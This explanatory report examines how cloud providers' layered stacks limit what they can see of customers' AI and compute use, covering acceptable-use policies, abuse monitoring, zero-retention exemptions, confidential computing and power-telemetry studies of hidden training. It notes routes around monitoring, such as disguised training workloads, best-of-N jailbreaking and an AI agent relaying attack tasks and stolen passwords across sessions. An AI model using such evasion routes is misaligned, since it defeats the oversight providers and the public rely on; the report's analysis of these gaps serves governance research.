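# Cloud providers' control of the stack and the problem of verifying how customers use AI and compute

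## How a cloud service is layered and what its rules forbid

Cloud computing is the rental of computing power, storage and software over a network. The provider buys, houses and maintains the machines, and customers pay for what they use. Amazon Web Services (AWS, Amazon's cloud business), Microsoft and Google are among the largest providers, and their customers range from corner shops to armed forces. These companies own data centres and the chips inside them, write the software that divides the machines among customers, and sell AI models, both their own and other firms', that run on those machines. Their contracts forbid harmful uses, but they have repeatedly said that they cannot see what a particular customer does with the service.

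A company can own everything from the building to the AI model without knowing what a customer uses it for, in large part because of how the service is designed. A provider's claim not to know may still sometimes be an excuse.

### The layers and who runs them

Engineers describe a cloud service as a stack of layers, called the cloud stack. The bottom layer is the data centre, with its power, cooling and cables, and the servers and chips inside it. The next layer is virtualisation software, which lets one physical computer behave like many separate ones, called virtual machines. Platforms (databases, translation tools, speech and face recognition) and AI models are above the virtual machines, and applications, the programs people open on a screen, are at the top. A job that a customer runs on the stack is a workload, and the data, prompts, outputs and code that the customer stores or processes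 there are customer content.

*Cloud Computing and International Security* (Mantellassi and Persi Paoli, 2024), written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, sets out core elements of cloud computing, two of which directly affect what a provider knows. Customers start and stop machines without dealing with anyone at the provider. Many customers also share the same hardware, while software keeps each one's data separate. Discussing every new job with the customer would make the service much slower and more expensive, and a bank would be unlikely to store its records on a machine where other customers could read them. The provider meters consumption for billing, so it always knows roughly how much a customer uses.

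The service model a customer buys determines how much of the stack the provider operates. For example, an intelligence agency might want to search its large archive of recorded phone calls.

With infrastructure as a service, the agency rents bare virtual machines and storage. The provider runs the building, the hardware and the virtualisation software. The agency installs and runs all other software, including the operating system, a transcription program and a search engine, and manages the recordings.

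With platform as a service, the provider also runs ready-made components, and the agency assembles an application from them. It might run the recordings through the provider's speech-to-text tool, then a translation tool, and store the output in the provider's database. This is far easier than building from scratch, so even small firms can sell such systems. The Thomson Reuters Foundation reported in November 2021 that LEO Technologies, a Californian company, was using AWS tools to monitor inmates' phone calls in several American prisons.

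With software as a service, the provider runs the whole application, as Google does with Gmail. The agency would open a finished call-analysis program in a browser and would only have to upload its recordings and decide whom to search for.

Companies also build these services on top of one another. Dropbox, the file-storage company, kept most of its users' files on Amazon's machines until about 2016. A person storing photographs dealt only with Dropbox, which was in turn a customer of Amazon.

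### Control, visibility and the parties to a military deployment

Control over a cloud service is the power to switch it off, limit it or change it. A provider can have that control without visibility, which is the ability to learn what a customer is doing with the service. Similarly, a landlord can cut the power to a workshop without knowing what the tenant makes there. The electricity meter may show heavy use, but that could come from either a kiln or a bread oven.

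A landlord usually has a key, but whether a cloud provider can access what a customer runs depends on the layer and the hardware. Where it can, it has generally promised customers to use that access only for limited purposes.

A provider that can't see what a customer is running also has only blunt control over it. Switching off a virtual machine stops everything inside it, including permitted work such as payroll as well as forbidden work such as a target list. To stop only the forbidden use, the provider has to find out which part that is or be told.

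When a military system runs on a commercial cloud, the organisations that know how it is used tend not to be the ones that can switch it off. The chips belong to the cloud provider or to a data-centre firm that leases capacity to it. The cloud provider rents out machines and platforms. A model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic supplies the AI model, usually with its own usage policy. A contractor builds the application and connects it to the military's data, and the end user is an analyst or officer. One firm can fill several of these roles, as Google does when it sells its own model on its own chips. In the arrangement that Anthropic, Palantir and AWS announced in November 2024 for US intelligence and defence agencies, separate firms fill them, with Anthropic's model working inside Palantir's software on Amazon's cloud.

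The officer knows what the system is for, and the contractor probably does too, having designed it with the officer's colleagues. The chip owner could shut the system down but may know only that somebody has leased the chips.

### What an acceptable-use policy does

An acceptable-use policy is the part of a cloud contract that lists what a customer may not do with the service. The provider writes it. Customers accept it by signing, or merely by using the service, and most take it as it stands because only the largest can bargain. (Israel's government did bargain, in the cloud contract with Google and Amazon known as Project Nimbus.)

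The contract makes the customer responsible for users who never signed it. AWS (2021) forbids customers to use its services for a banned purpose or to "facilitate or allow others to use" them for one. Google gives its cloud customers the same duty regarding third parties and end users. Microsoft's *For Online Services* terms, which cover its cloud products in general, extend the bans to anyone who gets access through the customer. So a contractor who rents the cloud is responsible for what the officer does with it, even though the officer has no agreement with the cloud provider.

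Amazon can post a new version of its policy at any time, and continued use counts as consent. Microsoft mostly fixes its terms for the length of a subscription, but customers of its AI services must follow the latest version of a separate code of conduct.

Providers enforce their policies mainly by cutting off service. Microsoft may suspend a customer who breaks its policy, but only as far as is reasonably necessary, and it must give reasonable notice first unless it believes the case is urgent. Google may suspend or terminate the service. AWS may investigate a suspected breach and remove or disable the content or resource involved, and the customer must help fix the problem. When judging whether a breach has occurred, AWS may also consider the customer's own efforts to catch forbidden activity, which leaves part of the policing to the customer.

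None of the three general policies sets fines, offers anything to people harmed by a customer, or requires customers to declare in advance what a workload is for. The remedies are useful only once the provider knows of or suspects a violation.

Providers have reserved somewhat broader rights over AI services. Under its Responsible AI Policy, AWS (2025) can ask customers about their intended uses, and customers agree to answer. Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct limits certain services to customers who have registered and been approved. Microsoft's general terms also allow it to run automated classifiers, which look for breaches, on AI services. It revised the terms to cover these classifiers in May 2026, according to its *Summary of Changes* (2026). Its general policy contains nothing comparable for customers who rent bare machines.

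### Surveillance, weapons and serious harm in the current policies

Each company thus has a general policy for its cloud and a more specific one for AI. Google's AI policy is the *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which covers the products that refer to it. The bans on the uses most at issue in military and police work compare as follows.

| Policy | Surveillance | Weapons | Violence and serious harm |
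|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, online services | No mention; bans unlawful use and violating the rights of others | No mention | Uses where a failure of the service could cause death or serious injury, unless the customer follows the high-risk rules |
| Microsoft, AI services | Unlawful surveillance; ongoing surveillance or persistent tracking of a person without valid consent; some police facial recognition | No mention | Any use that can inflict harm on individuals, organisations or society |
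| Google, cloud services | No mention; bans "invasive" purposes | Only for Google Maps Platform: assisting a use of weapons that breaks or is likely to break the law | Illegal activity, including violence that can cause death or injury |
| Google, generative AI | Tracking or monitoring people without their consent | No mention | Content that facilitates violence or incites it |
| AWS, all services | No mention; bans illegal activity and violating the rights of others | No mention | Threatening, inciting, promoting or actively encouraging violence or other serious harm |
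| AWS, AI services | Violating privacy rights, including by unlawful tracking, monitoring and identification | A lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation or control | Harassing or harming individuals or specific groups |

None of these texts forbids military use as such. The AWS rule on lethal functions comes closest to a weapons ban, but it does not cover a weapon that fires after a human has approved the shot. Microsoft's high-risk clause concerns breakdowns, so it applies to a death caused by a targeting system crashing but not to one caused by the system working as designed. Even where the clause applies, the customer may go ahead at its own risk if it designs the application so that an outage leaves people reasonably safe. Google went further in a separate document, its cloud terms of service. At least in their wording of about 2021, these terms barred uses that one would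 reasonably expect to lead to death or injury, and gave weaponry as an example.

The clauses on harm are wider but harder to apply to an army. AWS's general policy bans threatening, inciting, promoting and encouraging violence. People mostly do these things with words, so the clause fits an extremist website better than a fire-control system. Google lists violence as a kind of illegal activity, and a defence ministry would presumably reply that its violence is lawful. Microsoft's AI code, by contrast, bans any use that can harm individuals, which, read literally, would rule out nearly all combat applications and probably a good deal of ordinary policing. Microsoft still sells AI services to defence ministries, so the clause seems to leave the company to decide which harms count, and the code lets it withdraw access at its "sole discretion".

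Microsoft's public statements on surveillance are firmer than its contract language. Brad Smith, the company's president, has stated, "We do not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians." According to Windows Central's *Microsoft Azure data usage by ICE triples*, a spokesperson told the Guardian that Microsoft's approach is the same worldwide but declined to comment on how any specific customer uses the technology. Neither the acceptable-use policy nor the AI code contains the phrase "mass surveillance". Microsoft would have to base such a ban on the clauses about law and the rights of others or, where the customer uses an AI service, on the clauses about tracking without consent.

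Even with better monitoring, a provider might not be able to tell whether a customer had broken those clauses, because the relevant facts may not be in the cloud. Whether surveillance is unlawful may depend on a warrant, whether tracking is permissible may depend on consent, and whether a weapon is under human control depends on what happened in an operations room. An engineer who could read every file in the phone-call archive would learn that the agency was searching many people's calls, but might still not know whether a court had allowed it. In extreme cases the content would surely be enough to decide, but in less extreme ones the provider would have to ask the customer and judge whether to believe the answer.

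Which rules apply also depends on the layer a customer uses. Microsoft's and AWS's AI policies apply to AI services that the provider supplies. Microsoft has extended its code of conduct to other developers' models when customers run them through its Foundry platform. SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), an analysis by a licensing consultancy, says a provision in the July 2026 terms makes this explicit. But an agency that rents bare virtual machines and installs a freely available model on them is, under the policies' wording, using infrastructure. Only the provider's general policy binds it, and the general policies do not mention surveillance. A customer can therefore avoid the more specific bans by doing more of the work itself, which also means the provider sees less of that work.

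Microsoft's latest revisions do little about this. The four bans they added all protect Microsoft's own products. On 15 June 2026 Microsoft changed its acceptable-use policy and said the change was for clarity. SAMexpert compared the versions and found three new bans: on scraping data from a service, on reverse engineering it or extracting the weights of its AI models, and on getting round the limits Microsoft sets on its programming interfaces. Microsoft had added the fourth, a ban on copying product functionality, in May.

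### Early cases of a provider cutting off a customer

Providers do enforce these terms. The cases that reach the press are a skewed sample, because closing an account for spam or malware after an automated alert makes no news. They are still informative about uses that outsiders consider harmful. Three of the best-known cases involve Amazon.

In December 2010 AWS stopped hosting WikiLeaks, which was publishing leaked US diplomatic cables. WikiLeaks was advertising this use of AWS, so nobody had to discover it. Staff of US Senator Joe Lieberman had contacted the company about the site. AWS denied that government pressure was the reason and cited its terms, which require customers to hold the rights to what they publish.

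AWS suspended the social network Parler in January 2021, days after the attack on the US Capitol. Over the preceding weeks, it had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence, and it concluded that Parler could not remove such material effectively. The AWS policy dated July of that year contains a similar test, about a customer's own processes for finding forbidden content. Again the evidence was in the open, since anyone with an account could read the posts.

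NSO Group is the case closest to military and intelligence work. The Israeli company sells governments Pegasus, spyware that takes over a target's phone. In July 2021 Amnesty International published a forensic study of infected phones that traced Pegasus traffic to CloudFront, the AWS service that delivers web content from servers near the user. AWS then shut down the infrastructure and accounts linked to NSO and said it had acted quickly once it learned of the activity. More than a year earlier, in May 2020, the news site Motherboard had reported evidence that NSO was using Amazon's infrastructure to deliver malware. Amazon ran the machines and could close the accounts whenever it chose, but Amnesty, which had no power over the accounts, found the use by examining the phones of people NSO's customers had targeted.

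## What a provider can see at each layer

At every layer of the cloud stack, metering data is distinct from customer content. Metering data is what a provider collects to run a service and charge for it: hours of machine time, bytes stored and moved, the type of chip, the region and the name of the service called. When NSO's customers delivered spyware through CloudFront, for example, Amazon's billing system would have recorded how much data the accounts sent and in which parts of the world, but not what the data did to a phone. A provider holds metering data for every machine it operates, but who holds the customer content, and in what form, varies by layer.

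OpenAI's developer documentation similarly distinguishes customer content from "system data", which includes account details, usage statistics, bills and support requests. A customer that pays to keep its content in Japan, for example, gets no promise that its system data will stay there.

A provider's software can also process content without anyone at the company learning what is in it. A speech-to-text tool has to process the audio, but unless it also keeps a copy or checks the words, the company learns only how many minutes the tool transcribed.

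### Rented machines and storage

When a customer rents a virtual machine, the provider knows the machine type, the region and the hours used. The virtualisation software also measures processor load, disk activity and network traffic from outside the machine. AWS's standard monitoring tool, for example, reports processor load and network traffic for every machine, but it can report how much memory the customer's programs use only if the customer installs an extra program inside the machine. When an analyst searches the phone-call archive for a name, the provider sees a few seconds of extra load.

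The provider also carries the machine's traffic, so it can see the network addresses at both ends. An address is a strong clue if somebody has already linked it to a known operation. Most addresses lead only to an office network or another cloud.

Policy is part of what stops a provider from seeing inside an ordinary virtual machine. The virtualisation software controls the machine's memory, and some providers routinely copy the entire memory of a running machine to another server so they can repair the first one. In principle, the same software could save a copy for an engineer to read. AWS says its current servers give its staff no way to log in or read customers' memory, but AWS also writes the software that enforces this restriction and could presumably change it.

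With managed storage, the provider meters the volume, the number of reads and writes, and the region. It also stores the content, usually encrypted. Labels can reveal a little about what a customer is doing. AWS warns that text a customer enters in tags and name fields may end up in billing or diagnostic logs, so a folder named after an interception unit could appear in Amazon's records.

### The same meter readings for two call archives

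A provider can learn little from the totals. Suppose a customer stores 10,000 terabytes of recorded speech at 64 kilobits a second, the standard rate for a digital phone line. An hour of speech at that rate takes up 28.8 megabytes, so the customer has about 350 million hours of recordings, or roughly 40,000 years of continuous talk.

The customer might be an outsourcing company with 230,000 call-centre staff, each on the phone for six hours a day, 250 days a year. The largest such companies employ more people than that. The customer might also be an intelligence agency copying every call on a network that carries 5.7 million ten-minute calls a day. Either would fill the archive with recordings in a year.

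The storage bill is the same in both cases. If either customer ran the whole archive through the provider's speech-to-text tool, the provider would record about 21 billion minutes of use. Call centres transcribe, translate and search their recordings for ordinary commercial reasons, so the provider could not tell the two customers apart by the services they used either.

The provider would have to look beyond metered usage, starting with the name on the account. The name helps, but governments also run very large telephone services, such as those for taxes and pensions, and the account may belong to a contractor.

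### Encryption and who holds the keys

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It can protect data in transit, in storage or during processing, and each kind of protection keeps out different people.

Encryption in transit protects data between the customer and the service, but it ends at the machine that decrypts the request, which may belong to a third company. OpenAI, for example, has Cloudflare, a network company, decrypt requests to its American and European addresses inside the chosen region.

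Encryption at rest protects data on disks. The large providers apply it by default, normally with keys that they manage themselves. This protects a customer against a thief who walks off with a disk, but not against the provider. A customer can get more protection in several ways:

- It can manage the key within the provider's key service. The customer can then withdraw permission at any time and see a log of each use. While the permission stands, the provider's software decrypts the data whenever it needs to.
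- It can keep the key on its own equipment outside the cloud, so that the storage service has to ask for it over the network.
- It can encrypt everything before uploading it and never share the key. The provider then stores data that it cannot read at all, but its transcription and search tools cannot read it either.

An agency that chose the last option would have to rent bare machines and run its own transcription software on them. Most customers want the provider's tools and so give the provider's software access to their data.

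Customer-managed keys do not cover the prompt logs that Google keeps to check for abuse, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. A customer could control the key to its archive while Google controls the key to a log of the questions the customer asked an AI model about that archive.

### Confidential computing and remote attestation

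Processors normally work on decrypted data, so someone who controls the machine may be able to read it during processing. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. AWS, Microsoft and Google all sell some form of it, AMD and Intel build it into server processors, and Nvidia has offered it in its AI chips since the H100. Typically, the chip isolates a virtual machine's memory or encrypts it with a key that never leaves the chip, so the provider's virtualisation software cannot read that memory.

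Remote attestation also gives the customer evidence that the protection is switched on. As the machine starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the loaded code and settings and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer's key server compares the fingerprint with the expected one and releases the key that decrypts the data only if they match.

A valid attestation shows that the chip is genuine, that the isolation is on and that a particular piece of code has started, but not what the code is for. If the outsourcing company and the intelligence agency install the same transcription program with the same settings, their machines produce the same fingerprint, because the recordings arrive afterwards and are not part of it.

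A provider also learns little from a fingerprint if it has never seen the corresponding program. In principle, a customer could let an inspector approve a program in advance, perhaps one that logs every search or refuses to process more than a set number of phone lines. Attestation would then let the provider confirm that the approved program was running without reading any calls, but the customer could still run a different program on another machine.

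In 2025 academic researchers published attacks, including Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that used cheap hardware placed between the processor and the memory to defeat confidential computing on Intel and AMD chips. These attacks require physical access to the server, which a cloud provider has. Confidential computing therefore makes reading a customer's data difficult and unmistakably deliberate, but perhaps not impossible. The provider can also still see the type of chip, the hours and the traffic, and can still switch the machine off.

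Providers can also use attestation to reassure customers about monitoring. Tetali, who leads work on private infrastructure at OpenAI, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that attestation can give customers firm guarantees about how automated safety checks handle their data, making routine human access unnecessary. Tetali lists software updates and appeals among the unsolved problems. Updates are hard because each new version of the checking software has a new fingerprint, and somebody has to decide whether to trust it.

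### Abuse monitoring on AI services

Providers come closest to seeing how customers use AI when they run the model themselves, because the service has to decrypt a prompt to answer it. A classifier can then check the prompt and the response and assign each a category of harm and a level of confidence.

Until mid-2026, some services checked prompts and outputs for abuse without storing them. In April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described a fully automated system for Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from many developers. Classifiers scored prompts and outputs, and AWS looked for recurring patterns in the scores. Nobody at AWS read the text, and AWS did not store it.

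Anthropic changed its practice on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days' retention of prompts and outputs for these models and later ones of similar ability. Anthropic's reason is that some attacks show up only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will get through. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. A check that examines each request separately and keeps no record of it will often miss such attacks.

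By late 2026, the main services had adopted different rules. The AWS entries are based on the October 2026 version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* published for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud. AWS notes that services can vary by region. The Azure entry is based on a Microsoft blog post.

| Service and models | What the company keeps | What staff may read | Who can be exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
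| OpenAI, bought directly | Abuse logs, which may include prompts and responses, usually for up to 30 days | Default terms do not rule out review | Customers whom OpenAI approves |
| Anthropic, bought directly: Mythos and Fable models | All prompts and outputs for 30 days | Flagged content, through a small group of approved reviewers | Organisations that Anthropic has told they are eligible |
| Microsoft Azure: OpenAI models | A sample of flagged prompts and responses | The flagged sample | Approved customers, usually those with a Microsoft account team |
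| Google Cloud: most Google models | Flagged prompts, for up to 90 days | Flagged prompts | Customers with a negotiated master agreement, by default |
| Google Cloud: Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, inside the customer's environment | Flagged prompts | Master-agreement customers are exempt from human review by default |
| Google Cloud: Claude Mythos and Fable; GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | All prompts and responses, for up to 30 days | Flagged prompts | Projects that the model's developer approves, where it offers zero data retention |
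| Amazon Bedrock: most OpenAI models | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days | AWS describes only automated checks | Eligible customers, on request |
| Amazon Bedrock: Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic, for up to 30 days | Flagged traffic, read by AWS staff | Customers in an Anthropic programme, until 31 December 2026 |

After flagging a customer's activity, a provider often asks the customer about it. AWS may email the address on the account to ask how the customer is using Bedrock, and may suspend a customer who doesn't reply. Google's staff may also ask the customer to explain, and may suspend the service if the behaviour continues.

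These systems are poorly suited to the phone-call archive. The companies mostly name harms that appear in the text itself. AWS gives the example of content that incites violence. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and signs of stolen login details. A request to summarise a phone call and list the people mentioned in it contains none of these, and a call centre might send the same request. The agency's request is objectionable because of how the agency obtained the recording.

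The strictest retention rules also apply to the most capable models, and processing an archive of calls may not require them. OpenAI keeps no abuse-monitoring log for its transcription or audio translation services, even for customers without an exemption. The 30-day log begins only when the customer pastes the transcripts into a text model. Claude models older than Fable 5 kept their previous terms on Bedrock, according to AWS's *Data retention*. An agency could therefore transcribe, translate and summarise calls with tools that leave the provider little or nothing to examine later.

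Like the AI-specific policies, this monitoring generally does not cover models that customers install on rented machines. AWS has extended its classifiers a layer down in one case, to customised versions of Amazon's own Nova models that customers run on SageMaker, its platform for building and operating AI models. According to *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*, the classifiers check prompts and outputs, but the service stores neither. AWS can run these checks because it supplies the model as well as the platform.

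### Zero data retention and other exemptions

Under zero data retention, automated systems can still screen each request as it passes through and block or flag it. The provider then discards the text, so a reviewer cannot read the request later or compare it with earlier ones.

OpenAI offers approved customers either "Modified Abuse Monitoring", which keeps their content out of the abuse logs, or zero data retention, which also stops some features from storing data for the customer's later use. In return, these customers become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies. According to an answer on Microsoft's support forum, zero retention on Azure is available only through modified monitoring, typically to customers with an enterprise contract. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate when no person reviews the flags.

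The customers whose use is most contentious are probably also the most likely to get these exemptions. A defence ministry or large contractor usually negotiates a contract and has an account team, while a small business that signs up with a credit card gets the ordinary monitoring. A Google master agreement exempts a customer from prompt logging on most Google models without a further application. OpenAI requires customers who want their data stored in a region outside the United States to first get approval for one of the special monitoring arrangements. Governments often insist on keeping data in their own country, which in most of the regions OpenAI offers means modified monitoring or zero retention.

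Zero-retention agreements do not cover every feature. Anthropic, for example, keeps files that customers upload through its file service until the customers delete them. Its zero-retention terms for Claude Code, a programming tool, also let it store data where needed to obey the law or combat misuse. Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and staff review them. So a provider can build an exception into a zero-retention service when it has a strong enough reason, such as the legal duty to report this material.

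OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer on particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and read whatever the classifiers flag. Nothing else in the documentation comes as close to letting a provider regain visibility once it suspects misuse. But OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing, which gives a customer who is concealing misuse time to move the work elsewhere.

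Both AI companies have since looked for a way to monitor use over time without holding the data. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September 2026, after working on it with more than 100 customers, and opened a public beta in November. The customer stores its prompts and responses in its own cloud account and can encrypt them with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine a moving window of recent traffic and alert the customer's security team when they find a suspicious pattern. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer therefore has to provide the staff to handle alerts. The alerts contain no prompts or responses, and no one at Anthropic has to review them.

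OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, Private Safety Processing, which the company previewed in August. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account, and the customer can share the underlying text if it wants to appeal.

Such systems suit a bank that wants to know whether an employee, an intruder or a runaway AI agent is misusing its account, because the bank and the provider want the same thing. They work much less well when an organisation breaks the rules as a matter of policy, because the alert goes to the people responsible. Anthropic's announcement does not mention a separate signal to the company. OpenAI would at least have a category and a severity level, but these are weak evidence for cutting off a government, and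 an intelligence agency is unlikely to volunteer further details.

### When one company sells another's model

Many customers use a model through a cloud provider that did not develop it, so it may not be obvious which company sees their prompts. In Bedrock's original arrangement, the developer gives AWS a copy of the model, and AWS runs it and processes the prompts in an account that AWS owns. AWS says the developer has no access to that account, so the developer never sees the prompts.

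The June 2026 launch interrupted this arrangement. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Bedrock customers could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only in a mode that shared prompts and outputs with Anthropic for 30 days, with human review. Securosis, a security research firm, objected that customers had chosen Bedrock precisely to keep their data away from model developers. It also found that AWS told customers their data would leave AWS's security boundary, while Anthropic's support page said the data stayed in AWS. Securosis suggested that both statements could be true if Anthropic's systems and reviewers read the data where it was stored.

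By October, AWS's terms had changed again. AWS stored the Fable traffic, had its own staff review flagged items, and shared none of the text with Anthropic. In November, Google's terms still required customers who used Fable 5 or Mythos 5 through Google to allow Anthropic access to the data for abuse monitoring. Google stated that both it and the model developers ran automated tools on the logs. According to Pogorelec, under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards the cloud provider runs the checks on Bedrock and on Google's service, and the data stays in the provider's environment.

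Who can see a customer's data depends on the product as well as the model and the cloud. AWS customers can also buy Claude through Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the retained data under the same rules as for its direct customers. Two departments of one ministry could therefore both use Claude on Amazon's cloud, with AWS holding the record of one department's prompts and Anthropic holding the other's.

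The company that wrote the stricter rule may not hold the evidence of a breach. If a developer forbids the use of its model for surveillance but cannot see the prompts, it depends on the cloud provider to notice violations. AWS's April 2026 policy allowed it to share anonymised classifier scores with developers. These scores might show that a model attracts a lot of abuse, but not which customer is responsible.

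A developer can also learn about a use from the customer before it starts. AWS advises government customers to check the developer's policy on surveillance, facial recognition and predictive policing, and notes that the developer can approve some exceptions. A customer who applies for an exception presumably has to describe the project, but the developer learns nothing this way about customers who don't apply.

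A contractor further limits what the provider can see. If the contractor builds the application and owns the cloud account, analysts' questions reach the AI service under the contractor's name, so even a company that could read every prompt might not know who had asked.

### On-premises copies and air-gapped networks

Some customers want the cloud provider's technology in their own buildings. AWS, for instance, installs racks of its equipment in a customer's data centre and manages them over a link to the nearest AWS region. AWS receives metering data and reports on the machines' health, while the content can stay on the racks. A vendor of ordinary licensed software sees less. It knows what it sold, how many licences the customer holds and when they expire. Microsoft said in May 2025 that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers.

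An air-gapped deployment has no network connection to the provider. Google sells a version of its cloud that never has to connect to Google or to the internet. The system still produces metering data, but the customer holds it. The provider knows what equipment and software it delivered, and learns anything else only from the customer or from staff who visit. It sends updates by disk or through a controlled transfer point and gets little or no data back.

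An AI model on such a network may still have safeguards. Classifiers installed alongside it can block a request, and the model can refuse. But only the network's own administrators receive alerts, unless they choose to pass them on. Anthropic's Claude Gov models, made for US national-security customers, run on classified networks.

The provider's employees sometimes work inside the isolated network. AWS operates separate regions for US intelligence agencies, with staff who hold security clearances. Those employees may see the meters and perhaps learn a good deal about the work, but secrecy rules limit what they can tell colleagues outside. The company's policy team may be unable to learn what some of the engineers know.

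The less a provider can see of a system, the less it can control it. A provider cannot remotely switch off a system it cannot reach, but it can refuse to supply updates, repairs or new licences, which may take months to have any effect.

The layers compare as follows under default settings. Special contracts can move any of the boundaries.

| Layer | Visible to the provider | Hidden from the provider | Possible action |
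|---|---|---|---|
| Rented virtual machine | Hours, chip type, region, processor load, traffic volume and addresses | Programs, files and queries, unless the provider breaks into the machine's memory or disks | Switch off the whole machine or account |
| Rented machine with confidential computing | The same meter readings; a code fingerprint if the customer shares it | Memory contents, barring a physical attack; the purpose of the code | Switch off the whole machine or account |
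| Managed storage | Bytes, reads and writes, region, some names and tags | Meaning of the files; all content if the customer encrypts it first | Block access or remove known files |
| Managed speech or translation tool | Minutes or characters processed, region, account | Where the recordings came from; the words too, unless the tool logs them | Withdraw the tool from one customer |
| AI model bought from its developer | Usage totals; classifier flags; prompts and outputs during any retention period | Older prompts; all stored prompts under zero retention; facts outside the text | Block a request, question the customer, suspend the account |
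| AI model bought through another company's cloud | The cloud provider sees usage totals and any logs it keeps; the developer sees prompts only if the terms provide for sharing | Often the prompts, for the developer; the end user, for both companies, if a contractor owns the account | The cloud provider can suspend access; the developer may have to ask it to |
| Connected on-premises copy | Equipment health, capacity and metering data | Content on the customer's racks | Stop management, updates or support |
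| Air-gapped deployment | Equipment and software delivered, licence dates, whatever the customer reports | Meter readings, prompts, outputs and alerts | Refuse updates, repairs or renewal |

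## Studies of whether use can be inferred without reading customer content

A provider cannot tell an intelligence agency's phone-call archive from a call centre's by looking at billing totals, but it could collect much more detailed data. The current drawn by a GPU, the chip that does most AI work, varies from one millisecond to the next in a pattern that depends on the job. Where the provider runs the AI model itself, software could summarise the prompts so that no employee has to read them. Researchers have tested both ideas and have also designed programs that run checks inside protected hardware and release only the result.

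How useful these methods are for enforcement depends on what they detect. Some detect the kind of computation, such as whether a chip is training a model or running one. Others detect subject matter, such as whether a conversation is about medicine or phone calls. Most disputes about military use are about purpose, which is harder to detect because it includes who wants the result, what they will do with it and what authority they have.

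### Power, hardware counters and network traffic

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, over many steps. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to transcribe a call. In each training step, the chip runs the model forward, works backward to find how each weight contributed to the error, and updates the weights. Inference needs only the forward run. The backward run takes extra energy, and the update causes a brief dip in the current. When many chips train one model, they also exchange results after each step, so the power drawn by the whole data centre rises and falls about once a second.

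Early research used records from shared computing centres. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) released labelled data on processor, memory and file use, mainly to help operators run their machines more efficiently. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reported that classifiers trained on this sort of data had reached 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but warned that the result might not hold in a commercial cloud.

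In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine counters built into Nvidia GPUs once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. The non-AI jobs in their study included scientific simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a GPU's power cable and sampled the current ten million times a second. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a similar probe to check whether a GPU was doing only the work its operator had declared. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a single power meter for an entire data centre.

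Customers can disguise a workload, usually at some cost in speed, so all four studies also tested deliberate attempts to hide training.

| Study | Data | Undisguised work | Hardest disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy at separating training from everything else; wrongly flags 3.06% of other work | Finds 43–87% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, on one GPU | 97% accuracy at separating training, inference and non-AI work | Finds 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |
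| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings, with one small model on one GPU | Flags all training; one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | Flags at least 99.9% of five-second windows |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data-centre power | Finds at least 96% of training within five minutes, with 1% false alarms | Misses up to 73% of five-minute windows, but finds at least 87% of runs over a day |

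Kimpson's test left out the disguise that had given the two teams above the most trouble, so its near-perfect result is not directly comparable with theirs. All of the results also depend on conditions that a commercial cloud may not meet. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier worked well on GPU models that were not in its training data if it had been trained on a variety of others, but versions trained on a single consumer graphics card often scored below 50% on data-centre chips.

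The provider may also lack access to the readings. When a customer rents a virtual machine with its own GPU, the software that reads the counters normally runs inside the customer's machine, so the provider may have to rely on other sensors in the server. An external probe avoids this problem, and a cloud provider, unlike an outside inspector, can attach one at any time, but it would need a great many probes.

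Kimpson's method also needs a reference set of recordings of every permitted workload. With a short reference from a single day, the monitor flagged 29% of the same work on other days. If the reference lacked a declared workload, the monitor could sound an alarm almost continuously. If the reference included training by mistake, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign of failure. Cloud customers do not normally declare their workloads, and they change them constantly. At one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour, although the rate is uncertain because the test GPU was idle for most of that time.

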